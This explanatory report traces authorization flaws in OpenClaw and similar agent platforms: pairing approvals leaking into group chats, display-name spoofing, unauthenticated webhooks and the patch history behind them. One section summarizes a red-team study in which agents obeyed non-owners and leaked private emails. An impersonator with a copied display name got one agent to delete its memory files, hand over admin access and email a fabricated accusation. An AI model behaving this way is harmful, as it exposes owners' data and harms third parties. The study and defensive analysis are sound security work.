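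The same limit applies to credentials. Each person can connect a personal account with a model provider, and the gateway saves the credentials in its shared database. OpenClaw prevents other people from selecting that account, but according to its documentation, this doesn't isolate the credentials from administrators or from code running under the gateway's system account. People who need to keep secrets from each other need separate agents or gateways.

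Shared sessions also make it harder to establish who asked for what. If Ben adds an instruction while the agent is working on Ana's request, OpenClaw may merge the two into one turn. The participant history records that Ben contributed, but not which words were his. If Carl instead suggests a message and Ana accepts it, the agent receives it as Ana's message and acts with her access, while a label under the message credits Carl. This is reasonable because Ana approved the text, but she has to read it as carefully as she would write her own message.

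A session's creator or an administrator can turn on public access, which lets anyone with the address read the conversation without signing in. Tool results, the model's reasoning and file downloads stay private. The setting also covers future messages, so if Ben later asks a question in that session without noticing the setting, strangers can read the answer.

### When the model judges who has authority

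Once an ordinary request passes the sender check, the model often has to judge whether the person should get what they ask for. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make this judgment. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave on Discord and by email. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access.

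Every agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it, so these experiments did not depend on bypassing an allowlist. The study collected examples of failures and did not measure how often they occurred.

#### Obeying people who don't own the agent

The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look obviously harmful. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner. Under pressure from a supposedly urgent deadline, one of the Kimi agents gave another researcher a file with 124 email records, then the full text of nine emails that had nothing to do with that researcher.

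In another test, the team put invented personal information into an owner's emails. The agent refused a researcher's direct request for the social security number in one of them. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent supplied it unredacted, including the number, bank details and medical information. It had apparently reacted to the wording of the request, since the researcher had no more right to the email than to the number.

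Some failures involved who could see an agent's messages. One agent promised to reply "silently via email only" but posted the reply on Discord, where others could see it and learn that someone had entrusted the agent with a secret. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents didn't reliably keep track of who could see which conversation.

#### The owner's name in a new conversation

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In the conversation where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent noticed that the user ID had stayed the same and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private conversation under the same false name. The agent had no record of the earlier requests there and accepted the researcher as its owner, mainly because of the name and the tone of the messages.

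The researcher got the agent to delete the files that contained its memory, tool settings and character, change its name, and reassign administrative access. After the two weeks, another researcher used the same method to make the agent email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

In the display-name flaws described earlier, code compared the wrong value. Here the model correctly used the stable ID in one conversation but relied on the name in the next. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's Discord ID in the agent's standing instructions. The model would then have the right value in every conversation, but would still have to compare it each time. A check in code would give the same answer in both conversations because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

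#### How much the study proves

The agents also resisted many attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of messages with false signs of authority, such as tags that imitated an administrator's override. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study therefore shows that these failures can happen, but not that they are typical. The researchers had also given the agents far more freedom than a cautious operator would.

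Some of the successes were less solid than they looked. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, claiming to be their real owner and to have lost control of the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. In another case, a researcher asked the same two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied, although both used the same model. The one that refused later warned the other, which decided to be more careful.

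Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else. They write that, in practice, agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking "most urgently, recently, or coercively". *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) offers the related explanation that developers mostly build and test agents to help a single user. In a group, an agent may instead have to protect its owner's interests against the person it is talking to.

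Better models may make fewer of these mistakes. Shapira and colleagues doubt this will be enough, because a model receives instructions and other text in the same form and can't reliably authenticate either. OpenClaw's maintainers describe most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and they advise operators to assume that someone can manipulate the model.

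*Harness-MU* (2026) describes an agent for several users in which the surrounding system, not the model, marks each user as authorised or not. The system instructs the planning model to treat this as fact. The planning model writes guidance for the model that answers, leaving out the protected information. It must not even suggest a reply such as "only Ana can access this", because that would tell Ben who has permission.

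## Why did the same flaws return after they were patched?

In version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw's maintainers stopped paired people from using the agent in iMessage groups without separate permission. Version 2026.2.25 still had the flaw on Signal, LINE and several other channels. The maintainers then rewrote the code that builds the access lists, but in April researchers found that paired people could give commands in Matrix rooms.

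As far as the records show, nobody had repaired the Signal flaw, and the Matrix flaw may have appeared only after the general repair, so "returned" is a loose description of either. A wider repair in February would have fixed the Signal flaw, but it could not have fixed the Matrix flaw if the code containing it had not yet been written.

### From iMessage to Matrix

GCVE's *GHSA-G34W-4XQQ-H79M* (2026) names one affected file, which handled incoming iMessage messages. Correcting the rule there did not fix adapters that built their lists elsewhere. One of these was the adapter for BlueBubbles, a program that gives OpenClaw a second way to reach iMessage. In version 2026.2.25, the agent would have ignored Ben's request in an iMessage group if Ana had connected it through the built-in adapter, but could have obeyed him if she had used BlueBubbles.

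A researcher with the username tdjackey reported the four remaining cases, and version 2026.2.26 fixed them all. OSV's *GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w* (2026) covers Signal. GCVE's *GHSA-25PW-4H6W-QWVM* (2026) covers BlueBubbles, where the leak applied to reactions as well as messages. The BlueBubbles flaw, CVE-2026-32006, is the one that matched Ana's settings in the opening example. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-27024* (2026) covers LINE, and its *PT-2026-25470* (2026) covers group messages in general.

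| Where the leak occurred | Advisory | Published in 2026 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage groups | GHSA-g34w-4xqq-h79m | 18 February | 2026.2.14 |
| Signal groups | GHSA-wm8r-w8pf-2v6w | 2 March | 2026.2.26 |
| BlueBubbles groups | GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm | 3 March | 2026.2.26 |
| Group messages in general | GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4 | 3 March | 2026.2.26 |
| LINE groups | GHSA-gp3q-wpq4-5c5h | 12 March | 2026.2.26 |
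| Control commands in Matrix rooms | GHSA-2gvc-4f3c-2855 (CVE-2026-44110) | 17 April | 2026.4.15 |

Three of the four March advisories list the same repair commit, and the BlueBubbles advisory shares another commit with the general one, so the four are not independent discoveries. The maintainers had already made the first repair when tdjackey reported the general case, and they credited the report with confirming the problem independently.

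The advisories also leave out some adapters. The changelog in OpenClaw's repair commit lists the same fix for Mattermost and Telegram, and credits the Telegram fix to a different person. The leak therefore affected at least six adapters, counting iMessage. Its severity scores vary more between adapters than the flaw does, from 3.7 for Signal to 7.1 for LINE on the same version of the scale.

### What version 2026.2.26 changed

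Before the repair, LINE's checks for group and direct messages both called `normalizeAllowFromWithStore`, which added the pairing store to whatever list it received. It should have done this only for direct messages, but a programmer could not tell that from the function's name or inputs.

The maintainers split the work in two:

`mergeDmAllowFromSources(allowFrom, storeAllowFrom, dmPolicy)`

`resolveGroupAllowFromSources(allowFrom, groupAllowFrom)`

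The group function doesn't take the pairing store as an input, so a programmer can't pass the store to it by accident. The other function now has "Dm" in its name, so anyone who sees it in a group check should notice the mistake. These small changes offer better protection than a comment asking people to be careful.

Another commit moved the access decision into a central function, `resolveDmGroupAccessWithLists`, and removed code in individual adapters that rebuilt the lists. The maintainers also added tests across several channels and an automated check intended to block any future change that puts pairing-store entries back into the group lists.

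Mattermost's own list-building function was probably correct but redundant by the time the maintainers removed it in this commit. OpenClaw had added it in the earlier repair, together with tests that keep paired people off the group list. The history therefore does not support the security company Miggo's description of the function as part of the flaw that the commit removed.

Even after the repair, the central code returned two lists to each adapter, one for direct messages and one for groups, and the adapter could still use the wrong one.

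### The command check in Matrix

The advisory for the Matrix flaw, which Miggo reproduces, describes that kind of mistake. The adapter authorized control commands in rooms using an effective allowlist that included the pairing store. Because Ben was approved for private chat on Matrix, he could give commands in any room where he could post, even if he was on none of that room's lists.

The adapter accepted a command on the strength of several lists, and the repair changed one of them:

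`before: (allowFrom ∪ pairing store), room users, groupAllowFrom`

`after: allowFrom, room users, groupAllowFrom`

People the operator entered by hand in `allowFrom` are apparently still authorized for room commands. The fix removed only the people approved by code, whose permission was supposed to cover only the private chat.

A follow-up commit stopped the adapter from reading the pairing store when it handles a room message. This is the stronger of the two changes, because a later mistake in the room code can't leak a list that the code never loaded. The maintainers credited the report to the researcher nexrin and to Tencent's Keen Security Lab.

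The shared rule was correct throughout this episode. Its comment, "Pairing store is DM-only", appears in both the February repair and a copy of OpenClaw's code from April. But the rule did not protect an adapter that used another list to decide whether to allow commands.

### Was the Matrix flaw a regression?

A regression is a fault in something that used to work. If the Matrix flaw was a regression, OpenClaw's Matrix adapter used to reject Ben's command and later began to accept it.

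The records differ on which versions have the flaw. The maintainers' advisory limits it to versions after 2026.3.28. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44110* (2026) also includes 2026.3.28, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44110* (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-44110 Detail* include every version before 2026.4.15.

The widest range of affected versions deserves little weight, because OSV enters 0 as the first affected version when nobody has identified the change that introduced a flaw. Its record for the Signal flaw includes the note "Unknown introduced version / All previous versions are affected". This default helps operators, who update when in doubt, but historians can learn almost nothing from it about when the flaw was introduced.

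The code history gives some support to the narrower range. The maintainers rebuilt the Matrix adapter in March 2026, after the February repair, and programmers who rebuild an adapter may have to rewrite its permission checks. OpenClaw's documentation for a version that uses matrix-js-sdk, Matrix's official software library, is dated 19 March, and the commit *Matrix: rebuild plugin migration branch* was in the repository by 23 March.

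If the flaw arrived with the rebuild, though, version 2026.3.28 should probably contain it too, yet the maintainers' range of affected versions starts just after that one. A smaller change may have introduced the flaw a few days later, or the start of the range may only reflect which versions somebody tested.

The repair commits can't settle this because they establish only where the affected range ends, not where it begins. Miggo's copy of the advisory confirms that they are in 2026.4.15 but not in 2026.4.14. A new flaw in rewritten code seems more likely, but proving it would require running the same test on the old and new adapters, and none of these records includes one.

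If the old adapter also had the flaw, the February repair missed it. That would be a less interesting failure, but the operator would have been just as exposed.

### Were fifteen separate adapters to blame?

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the recurring flaws to different people solving the same problem from scratch. Programmers wrote each of OpenClaw's 15 adapters separately, following the conventions of one messaging service, and had no common function for establishing a sender's identity.

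The study covers 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and compares them with an earlier set of 190 from February. The three largest categories changed as follows:

| Part of OpenClaw | February set (190) | April set (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to the gateway | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Messages coming in from channels | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Rules for running shell commands | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |

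Incoming messages gained 84 advisories between the two sets, more than any other part of the system and 30% of all those added. One would expect this if the same errors existed in many adapters and researchers were working through them one by one.

But the counts can't show what the errors were. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the whole category to "a single recurring root cause", the use of changeable names to identify people. However, they closely analyzed only the 35 advisories from February, and they attribute only 13 of those to names. Ten concern webhooks, the web addresses to which services deliver messages. In those cases, an adapter failed to verify that a message came from the service. The other 12 concern leaked credentials and unsafe text that reached the agent. The study doesn't break down the 84 later cases in this way.

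The study also wrongly files one of the 13, the iMessage leak, under changeable names. Ben never changed his name and the adapter identified him correctly, but his identifier was on a list where it didn't belong.

Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single shared function for choosing the right identifier, "implemented once and audited once", would have prevented all 13 flaws. But that function would not have prevented the iMessage leak, because it would have returned Ben's correct identifier and the adapter would then have found him on the merged list. Their argument is much stronger for Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, where the code compared the wrong value.

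Several channels also shared a function that had the same leak. OSV's description of the Signal fix refers to shared policy code "used by Signal and other channels", so Signal probably got the leak from that code.

The iMessage repair left LINE and Mattermost exposed because their adapters each built group lists in their own code. Separate adapters also help to explain a flaw that survived the February rewrite, which centralised those lists. OSV reports that until version 2026.3.28, the Google Chat and Zalouser adapters both turned a restricted group into an open one. Two adapters still had the same flaw a month after the rewrite, which suggests that the maintainers had centralised too little.

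### The right list for the wrong decision

In the Matrix flaw, as in several others, the code took a list made for one decision and used it for a different one. The iMessage adapter came close to the same problem after its own patch, because it still passed the direct-message list, including the pairing store, to the function that decided whether to allow group commands.

Fixes for two more cases followed in versions dated within ten days of the Matrix repair. According to GitLab's *GHSA-c28g-vh7m-fm7v* (2026), version 2026.4.21 stopped a public channel's wildcard from authorizing owner commands. OSV reports that version 2026.4.25 stopped an owner wildcard from carrying over between channels.

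Having every adapter call the same list-building function would not fix any of these errors. The code can build a list correctly and correctly identify a person on it, yet still use the list to permit something it wasn't meant to cover. This misuse of lists explains the flaws after February better than the use of separate adapters does. It also explains why those flaws cluster around control commands, for which OpenClaw often has no dedicated list and has to reuse another.

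Some repairs copied the logic, which made it harder to notice that one check was borrowed from another. In *fix(slack): gate DM slash command authorization*, the maintainers corrected Slack's slash commands and left a comment asking programmers to "Keep this aligned with the Slack message path". The advice is sensible, but nothing enforces it. Anyone who later changes the message check has to know that a second copy exists in another file, and the comment is in that file.

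OpenClaw's Telegram code needed a similar correction. The title of the fix, *fix(telegram): use group allowlist for native command auth in groups*, implies that the earlier code did not use the group list properly for commands in groups. This mistake reflects the same confusion over which list to check, but it isn't necessarily another security flaw, because it can shut out people who should have access as easily as it can admit people who shouldn't.

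By version 2026.6.9, OpenClaw's maintainers had deprecated the central function from February, meaning that it still worked but programmers should switch to a newer one called `resolveChannelMessageIngress`. The shared code now included the rule that Matrix broke, and the notes on the old functions were updated to specify that group commands use the configured lists and not the pairing store.

### Tests that required the leak

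Four of the old tests for the shared function passed only if the leak was present. A programmer who noticed the iMessage advisory and tried to fix that function could therefore reasonably have concluded that the fix had broken something.

The old test put `owner3` in the pairing store, whereas the new Mattermost test puts `user:attacker` there. If the paired person is another owner, the merge is a convenience. The names suggest that the programmers started checking for the leak only once they imagined someone other than an owner being paired.

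The tests preserved a mistaken intention, but they probably did not create the flaw, since people usually write tests to match what they already intend the code to do. The old tests for Telegram usernames and Nextcloud display names also preserved mistaken intentions, which makes this one of the better-supported explanations for why unsafe behaviour lasted.

The shared tests do not explain the Matrix flaw, because by then they expected the right result and the new coverage included messages and reactions on several channels. The BlueBubbles advisory describes the automated check as a guard on how code composes the group lists. The Matrix adapter's error was in choosing which list to use for commands, so the check may not have covered it. The April fix added a test for this case, in which a paired person tries to give a command in a room.

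Regression tests are good at preventing a known mistake from returning in the same place, but much weaker at preventing the same kind of mistake in a different function.

### Did speed and AI-written code make it worse?

OpenClaw changes quickly. In February 2026, AISLE counted 3,400 open pull requests, which are proposed changes waiting for a decision. In August, one release contained 784 pull requests from 134 contributors, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.2*. A reviewer looking at a new Matrix adapter among hundreds of other changes has little time to check whether each of its lists is the right one.

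Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, concedes part of this on the project's blog. He writes that the team "shipped fast even when fast hurt", although he is referring to security fixes that left ordinary users without some features. He also used to make the releases alone. Two people now make them, with scripted steps and approval, and automated tests run whole agent tasks on every pull request.

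Speed is a plausible contributor, especially if the Matrix rebuild introduced the April flaw, but the evidence is circumstantial. Testing this would require comparing how many flaws hurried and slower changes introduced, relative to the amount of code changed, which can't be done from the release counts alone.

AI-written code raises the same difficulty. AI tools helped write OpenClaw's access checks. The fix for Telegram commands lists a human and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-authors, and Vibe Security Radar traced the flaw in per-sender tool rules to a change co-authored with Claude Code. These examples show only that AI helped with one repair and with one change that allegedly introduced a flaw.

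A co-author label is also a poor measure of who wrote what. A programmer may accept a model's code without adding the label, or add it after the model has written only the tests. Without knowing how much of OpenClaw's code came from models, nobody can tell whether that code has more flaws than the rest.

A more specific reason to suspect AI tools is that they tend to follow the patterns already in a codebase. If the neighbouring adapter merges two lists and a passing test confirms it, a model may well do the same in the next adapter. But a human contributor in a hurry would too, and the history of the Mattermost code doesn't show who or what repeated the merge there.

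### Perhaps more people were looking

A rising number of advisories can also mean that more people are searching for flaws. AISLE reported in February that its autonomous AI system had found, within a couple of weeks, the flaws behind 15 of the 73 OpenClaw advisories published by then.

The dates in the study by Suwansathit and colleagues point the same way. They divide the 470 advisories into three waves, which work out to very different daily rates:

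- 31 January to 16 February: 73 advisories, about 4 a day
- 17 to 28 February: 150 advisories, about 12 a day
- 1 March to 15 April: 247 advisories, about 5 a day

Changes in how many people were searching for flaws, and in how quickly the maintainers published them, explain the peak in the second half of February much better than changes in the quality of OpenClaw's code, which did not become three times worse and then recover in March.

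Researchers can also use a published fix to look for similar flaws. The iMessage advisory appeared on 18 February, and within about ten days tdjackey had reported the same leak elsewhere. It is unknown whether the advisory prompted that search, but looking for variants of known flaws is now a standard method. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an automated process that searches for variants of old flaws. The company's team built it in a day with OpenAI's tools, and almost everything it produced was useful.

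Searching 15 adapters for one such pattern can yield 15 advisories. Part of the growth in the channel category therefore comes from both duplicated flaws and the search for them, and the counts don't show how much each contributed.

The reports are an even worse measure than the advisories. Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which the maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 87% of the reports rated critical. Steinberger says fewer reports have come in since then and attributes the drop to the hardening of the system. That may be right, but the maintainers also wrote down which kinds of report they would reject, and people may have stopped sending those.

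More searching for flaws explains very well why the Signal, BlueBubbles and LINE flaws became public when they did. It doesn't explain why they were in the code, or why a repair for iMessage didn't remove them. This explanation works for Matrix only if the flaw was old. If programmers introduced it in March, more searching explains only why it was found in April.

### The Trail of Bits audit

Trail of Bits later examined OpenClaw itself as part of Patch the Planet, its programme with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, none of them critical: 2 high-severity, 16 medium and 6 low. The auditors searched with AI tools and had people review the results, and the maintainers included the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and a long-term support version,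 2026.7.33.

The total alone is weak evidence that OpenClaw was repeating its mistakes. The programme also found new flaws in other projects that had already been reviewed. In Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, one maintainer says it found nine in four days in a project that had already had a professional audit and "countless" AI audits. Trail of Bits chose to publish that testimonial, so the result can't be taken as typical, but it shows how much a new search can find in code that others have already examined.

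The kinds of flaw are more informative than their number. ClawBeat lists several recurring problems:

- Permissions did not carry over correctly through requests with several steps.
- The code used more than one internal name for the same thing.
- The agent checked one resource or action and then used another.

These flaws closely resemble the earlier ones. A dashboard's request couldLose its permission limits when it passed through a chat command. The code could accept a group's identifier where it expected a person's. On Teams and three other channels, the agent checked who was asking but not which room they had asked it to read. The maintainers fixed that last flaw in 2026.8.1 too, but that doesn't prove that the auditors found it.

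The audit also raised the problem of access withdrawn during a task. An agent can work for hours, and Ana may withdraw Ben's access while it is still working for him. If the code checked his permission only when the task began, her decision has no effect until the task ends. According to ClawBeat, the lesson is that the agent must recheck permissions during long tasks so that a withdrawal takes effect at once.

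## Do other agent platforms make the same mistakes?

Several developers of other agent platforms made the same mistakes as OpenClaw, even though they wrote their own code. They skipped the permission check for some kinds of event, or accepted an identity that a stranger could supply. The kind of product is therefore at least partly to blame, though OpenClaw's rapid growth may also have contributed to its errors. The published records are too brief to show whether private approvals also carried over into groups on any other platform, as they did on OpenClaw.

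### Copies and rewrites

A flaw in a product that resembles OpenClaw may come from OpenClaw's own code. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes five products built on OpenClaw, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. If all five let an unauthorized user into a group because they contained the same faulty adapter, that would still be one mistake. Finding the flaw in a rewrite, whose developers borrowed OpenClaw's ideas but not its code, would be better evidence that other developers make the same mistake.

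The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026) covers both kinds. Researchers at the institute, which belongs to the Chinese security company 360, had their own AI agent search OpenClaw and ten derivative products for flaws. The agent checked each product's components against records of known flaws, traced data between files, and looked for gaps in the code's logic. The researchers confirmed 23 flaws, including four in OpenClaw and seven in the agent Nanobot.

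The survey also covered five typical products that add features around an OpenClaw core. These products inherit OpenClaw's flaws and can take longer to fix them. Their developers often get no advance warning, can't easily repair OpenClaw themselves, and have to package and test each patch before releasing it to users. If they have customised OpenClaw heavily, the patch may also break something.

One business product, which the institute does not name, still contained an old login flaw from OpenClaw. Once a program had logged in from a private network address, the server accepted later web requests from that address without a separate login, so one login could let in anyone who shared the address. The flaw resembles the one in the pairing store, which also lost part of a permission's scope. But both flaws came from OpenClaw's code, so they don't show whether other developers make the same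 mistake.

### What the 360 study shows about permissions

The institute argues that rewrites repeat OpenClaw's flaws because they share its design. It gives two examples, neither of which concerns permissions. The first involves agents that fetch web pages, which should refuse addresses on the operator's internal network. OpenClaw had failed to refuse some of these addresses when they were written in an unusual format, and a rewrite made the same kind of mistake. In the second, a rewrite did not check the names of files sent through Feishu, so a sender could place a file outside the agent's working folder. OpenClaw had once mishandled file names too.

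Programmers made both mistakes in ordinary web software long before AI agents existed. The examples show that developers can repeat an old mistake when they write new code to solve the same problem. That could also happen with permission checks, since every multi-channel agent has to identify senders and groups on several services, but the examples don't establish it.

Another rewrite in the study comes closer to making the same mistakes. A program could connect to this agent by submitting a six-digit pairing code, and the server locked out any client that guessed too often. But the server identified clients only by a network address in the request, which the client could change. An attacker could therefore pose as many clients, keep guessing, and gain administrator access. In OpenClaw's chat pairing, guessing a code achieves nothing because the operator has to approve it.

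The study's list of flaws also has five entries labelled "Access Control Bypass", three for Nanobot and two for an agent called PicoClaw. Both PicoClaw entries and one of Nanobot's are rated high severity. The list doesn't describe the flaws, and its Chinese register numbers don't identify the matching CVE entries.

The access-control label also covers flaws that have nothing to do with chat permissions, so it isn't enough to identify what went wrong. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19244* (2026) concerns the limits on which external tools Nanobot may use, and OSV's *CVE-2026-15319* (2026) concerns the network addresses that PicoClaw's launcher accepts. Separate advisories describe flaws in how the two agents handle messages.

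### Nanobot and PicoClaw

Nanobot runs on the operator's own machine and accepts messages from email, Telegram, WhatsApp, Slack and other services, according to Adversa AI's *Nanobot Agent Security Risks*. Its channel code is in Python, whereas OpenClaw uses TypeScript, so Nanobot's developers can't have copied OpenClaw's permission checks line for line.

A single punctuation mark could defeat Nanobot's allowlist. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-36101 · Nanobot · Nanobot* (2026) explains that the code split sender addresses at the character `|`, a step the developers had added for Telegram (CVE-2026-31977). The Telegram adapter probably joined a user's number and username with that character, so that either could match the list. On another service, the same character could be part of an address that a stranger had chosen:

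`one sender, x|y → two candidates, {x, y}`

`allow if either candidate is on the allowlist`

If the check worked this way, Carl needed only an address with one part that matched an approved entry. That would have given him access to all the agent's tools and files. Positive Technologies knew of no fixed version when it published its entry on the flaw in April 2026.

The splitting happened in a base class, which is code that all of Nanobot's adapters share. Suwansathit and colleagues proposed a shared function to fix OpenClaw's identity flaws. Nanobot already had shared code for this purpose, but it applied a Telegram convention to services where that convention was unsafe. A shared check therefore has to preserve the differences between services, or one mistake will affect all of them.

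Like OpenClaw's iMessage patch, Nanobot's first fix for its WhatsApp connection closed one route of attack but left another open. The program that connected Nanobot to WhatsApp originally accepted connections from the network without a password, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-2577* (2026), which let an attacker read and send the operator's messages. The developers then restricted connections to the operator's own machine, but a web page open in the operator's browser can also make connections from that machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-35589* attributes this second flaw to the incomplete fix.

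Sipeed's PicoClaw had authorisation flaws in its group message handlers for two workplace chat services. MITRE's *Sipeed PicoClaw Group Message wecom.go dispatchIncoming authorization* (2026) covers WeCom, and OSV's *CVE-2026-16197* (2026) covers Feishu. Both flaws affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.2.9. As in OpenClaw, two adapters in the same product failed at the same task. Neither record identifies the missing or incorrect check, so PicoClaw may have admitted everyone in a group or reused a private approval there.

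The GitHub reports about both flaws were closed automatically for inactivity, and neither flaw's record lists a fix. The severity scores are moderate at most. MITRE's record gives the WeCom flaw 5.3 on CVSS 4.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16197* (2026) gives the Feishu flaw 2.1.

### The same gap in PraisonAI

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, is the clearest match for OpenClaw. Operators can list the people and Slack rooms the agent should accept. Slack reports ordinary messages and mentions of the agent as different events, and PraisonAI had a handler for each. According to GitLab's *GHSA-qvpf-j64c-jmhr* (2026), only the handler for ordinary messages checked the lists.

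The advisory, which Corgea's *PraisonAI Slack app_mention bypasses configured user/channel authorization* reproduces, includes a test of both handlers with the same input:

| Sender | Room | Ordinary message | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Not approved | Refused | Accepted |
| Not approved | Approved | Refused | Accepted |
| Approved | Not approved | Refused | Accepted |
| Approved | Approved | Accepted | Accepted |

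The first three rows show the flaw. In the last row, an approved person could use the agent through both handlers, so a broken test does not explain why the ordinary handler refused the others. The flaw has a severity score of 8.3.

The gap affected versions 3.11.0 to 4.6.58. Version 3.10.24 had no Slack adapter, so the gap probably dates from when the developers first added one. It can't be the result of a failed patch. The developers wrote a correct check but did not use it in the neighbouring handler. OpenClaw's programmers made the same mistake with reactions and buttons.

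PraisonAI can also ask people in a Discord room to approve a dangerous tool call before it runs. GitLab's *GHSA-8579-rgg5-ph2m* reports that anyone who could post in the room could approve the call by writing "yes". The code had no list of approvers and did not require the answer to be a reply to the request. Similarly, a group's identifier in OpenClaw's `commands.allowFrom` gave every member of the group permission to run commands.

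Hermes, the agent from Nous Research, also had flaws in individual adapters. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14627* (2026) reports an authentication error in the function that checks whether a Discord user is allowed, and its *CVE-2026-17432* (2026) reports faulty access control in the adapter for the messaging service SimpleX. Both flaws have low severity scores, 2.9 and 1.3, because they are difficult to exploit.

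Hermes's setting names could also mislead an operator who switches from OpenClaw. OpenClaw's `groupAllowFrom` lists people, but on WeCom the Hermes setting `group_allow_from` lists groups, according to Nous Research's *WeCom (Enterprise WeChat)*. Hermes also accepts everyone on WeCom by default, in private chats and groups, while OpenClaw's defaults are stricter. These are documented choices, not flaws, but Ana could easily open her agent to forty people if she assumed the two products worked alike.

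Vulners' *CVE-2026-6823* reports that channels in OpenHarness, another agent project, inherited a default sender setting that let anyone through. OpenHarness and Nanobot both come from HKUDS, so they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than projects from two unrelated teams would be.

Published flaws also can't show how common these errors are. Researchers rarely report on an agent whose checks all worked, and someone who knows OpenClaw's flaws will tend to look for the same ones elsewhere. Still, the PraisonAI case shows that a separate codebase can have the same gap, and the Nanobot case shows that a centralised check can be wrong.

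### When the caller chooses the sender's name

ZeptoClaw, a personal AI assistant, could receive messages through a generic webhook. Each request contained a `sender` and a `chat_id`, and ZeptoClaw compared the sender with its allowlist. GCVE's *GHSA-46Q5-G3J9-WX5C* (2026) explains that the caller supplied both values and, by default, did not have to authenticate (CVE-2026-32231).

Suppose Ana is on the allowlist and Carl can reach the webhook:

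`actual caller: Carl`

`sender in his request: ana`

`allowlist: {ana} → accepted`

Carl could also choose the conversation, so his message might enter someone else's chat. Mondoo gives the flaw a score of 8.2 and lists version 0.7.6 as the fix.

ZeptoClaw's webhook flaw differs from OpenClaw's display-name flaws. When Carl copied Ben's name on Nextcloud Talk, the service still supplied Carl's real identifier, and OpenClaw could have used it. ZeptoClaw's webhook had no verified identifier to check. Comparing `sender` more strictly would not have helped, because Carl could enter exactly the right value.

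An access token, a secret that the caller has to include in the request, would keep Carl out. But a token identifies the program that sends the request, and any program that has the token could still name Ana as the sender. The token is enough if only Ana controls the program. If the program forwards messages for several people, it has to establish who sent each message before it fills in the sender field.

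PraisonAI, like some OpenClaw adapters, accepted webhook messages from WhatsApp and the project-management service Linear without verifying where they came from. It checked message signatures only if the operator had configured a secret, which a fresh installation lacked, according to GitLab's *GHSA-x92v-rpx6-p6cw* (2026). The missing secret disabled the check, much as an empty sender list opened OpenClaw's Google Chat groups.

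### When a group's identifier works as a key

LobeChat, also called LobeHub, lets users put several AI agents together in a chat group. The members that matter here are agents, not people. VulnCheck's *LobeChat broken object level authorization via chat group agent operations* reports that a logged-in user could list the agents in another user's group, change their roles and order, or remove them (CVE-2026-59100). Three operations looked up the group by its identifier and did not check whose group it was:

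`affected: group identifier = g`

`expected: group identifier = g and owner = requester`

This flaw let any logged-in user who supplied the right identifier reach the group, even if they didn't belong to it. The flaw in OpenClaw's `commands.allowFrom` was different because it depended on an entry the operator had made. OpenClaw's failure to check which room a user had asked it to read is a closer match, because in both cases the code accepted the requester without checking their rights to the group or room they named.

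The flaw scores 2.3 on CVSS 4.0 and 5.0 on CVSS 3.1. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55300 · Lobe Chat · Lobe Chat* (2026) recommends version 2.3.0 or later. LobeChat had the same omission elsewhere. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58580* (2026) describes functions that used only the message identifier to select which messages to change, although neighbouring functions also checked the user. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59098* (2026) describes a more serious flaw, scored 7.1, in a search function that could return text from other users' files.

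Web developers know this error well, and it can occur in any program that stores several users' data. NanoClaw, another agent, had a version of it involving messaging services. Before version 2.1.0, an administrator responsible for only some groups of agents could connect a channel to a group they weren't responsible for, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56694* (2026). People on that channel might then have observed or controlled agents that the administrator had no right to share.

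### Workplace apps before AI agents

Some of these problems are older than chat-based AI agents. In a USENIX paper, researchers tested how Slack and Microsoft Teams control third-party apps such as Zoom and Dropbox. Both services used two levels of permission. A fixed scope determined what kind of action an app could take, such as reading private messages, and further rules limited where it could do so, for example only in rooms someone had invited it to.

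The researchers assumed that an attacker had persuaded one member of a workspace to install a malicious app. By default, any member could install one. They then built test apps and tried three kinds of attack:

- **Giving orders in a user's name.** Teams did not tell an app whether a message came from a person or from another app writing on that person's behalf. A malicious app could make the app for the code-hosting service Bitbucket accept changes to a user's code. In the official Teams directory, 427 apps (33%) acted on such messages.
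- **Taking over a command.** Slack apps shared one set of slash-command names. A test app renamed its harmless command to `/zoom` and received the requests that users meant for Zoom. In the official directory, 270 apps already used a command name that another app had registered.
- **Reading private rooms.** Slack expanded links to private messages when they appeared in a user's personal chat. An app with access to that chat could read the preview, even if it had no permission to read the original room. Only 11 of the 1,640 apps without that permission had the other permissions they needed to do this.

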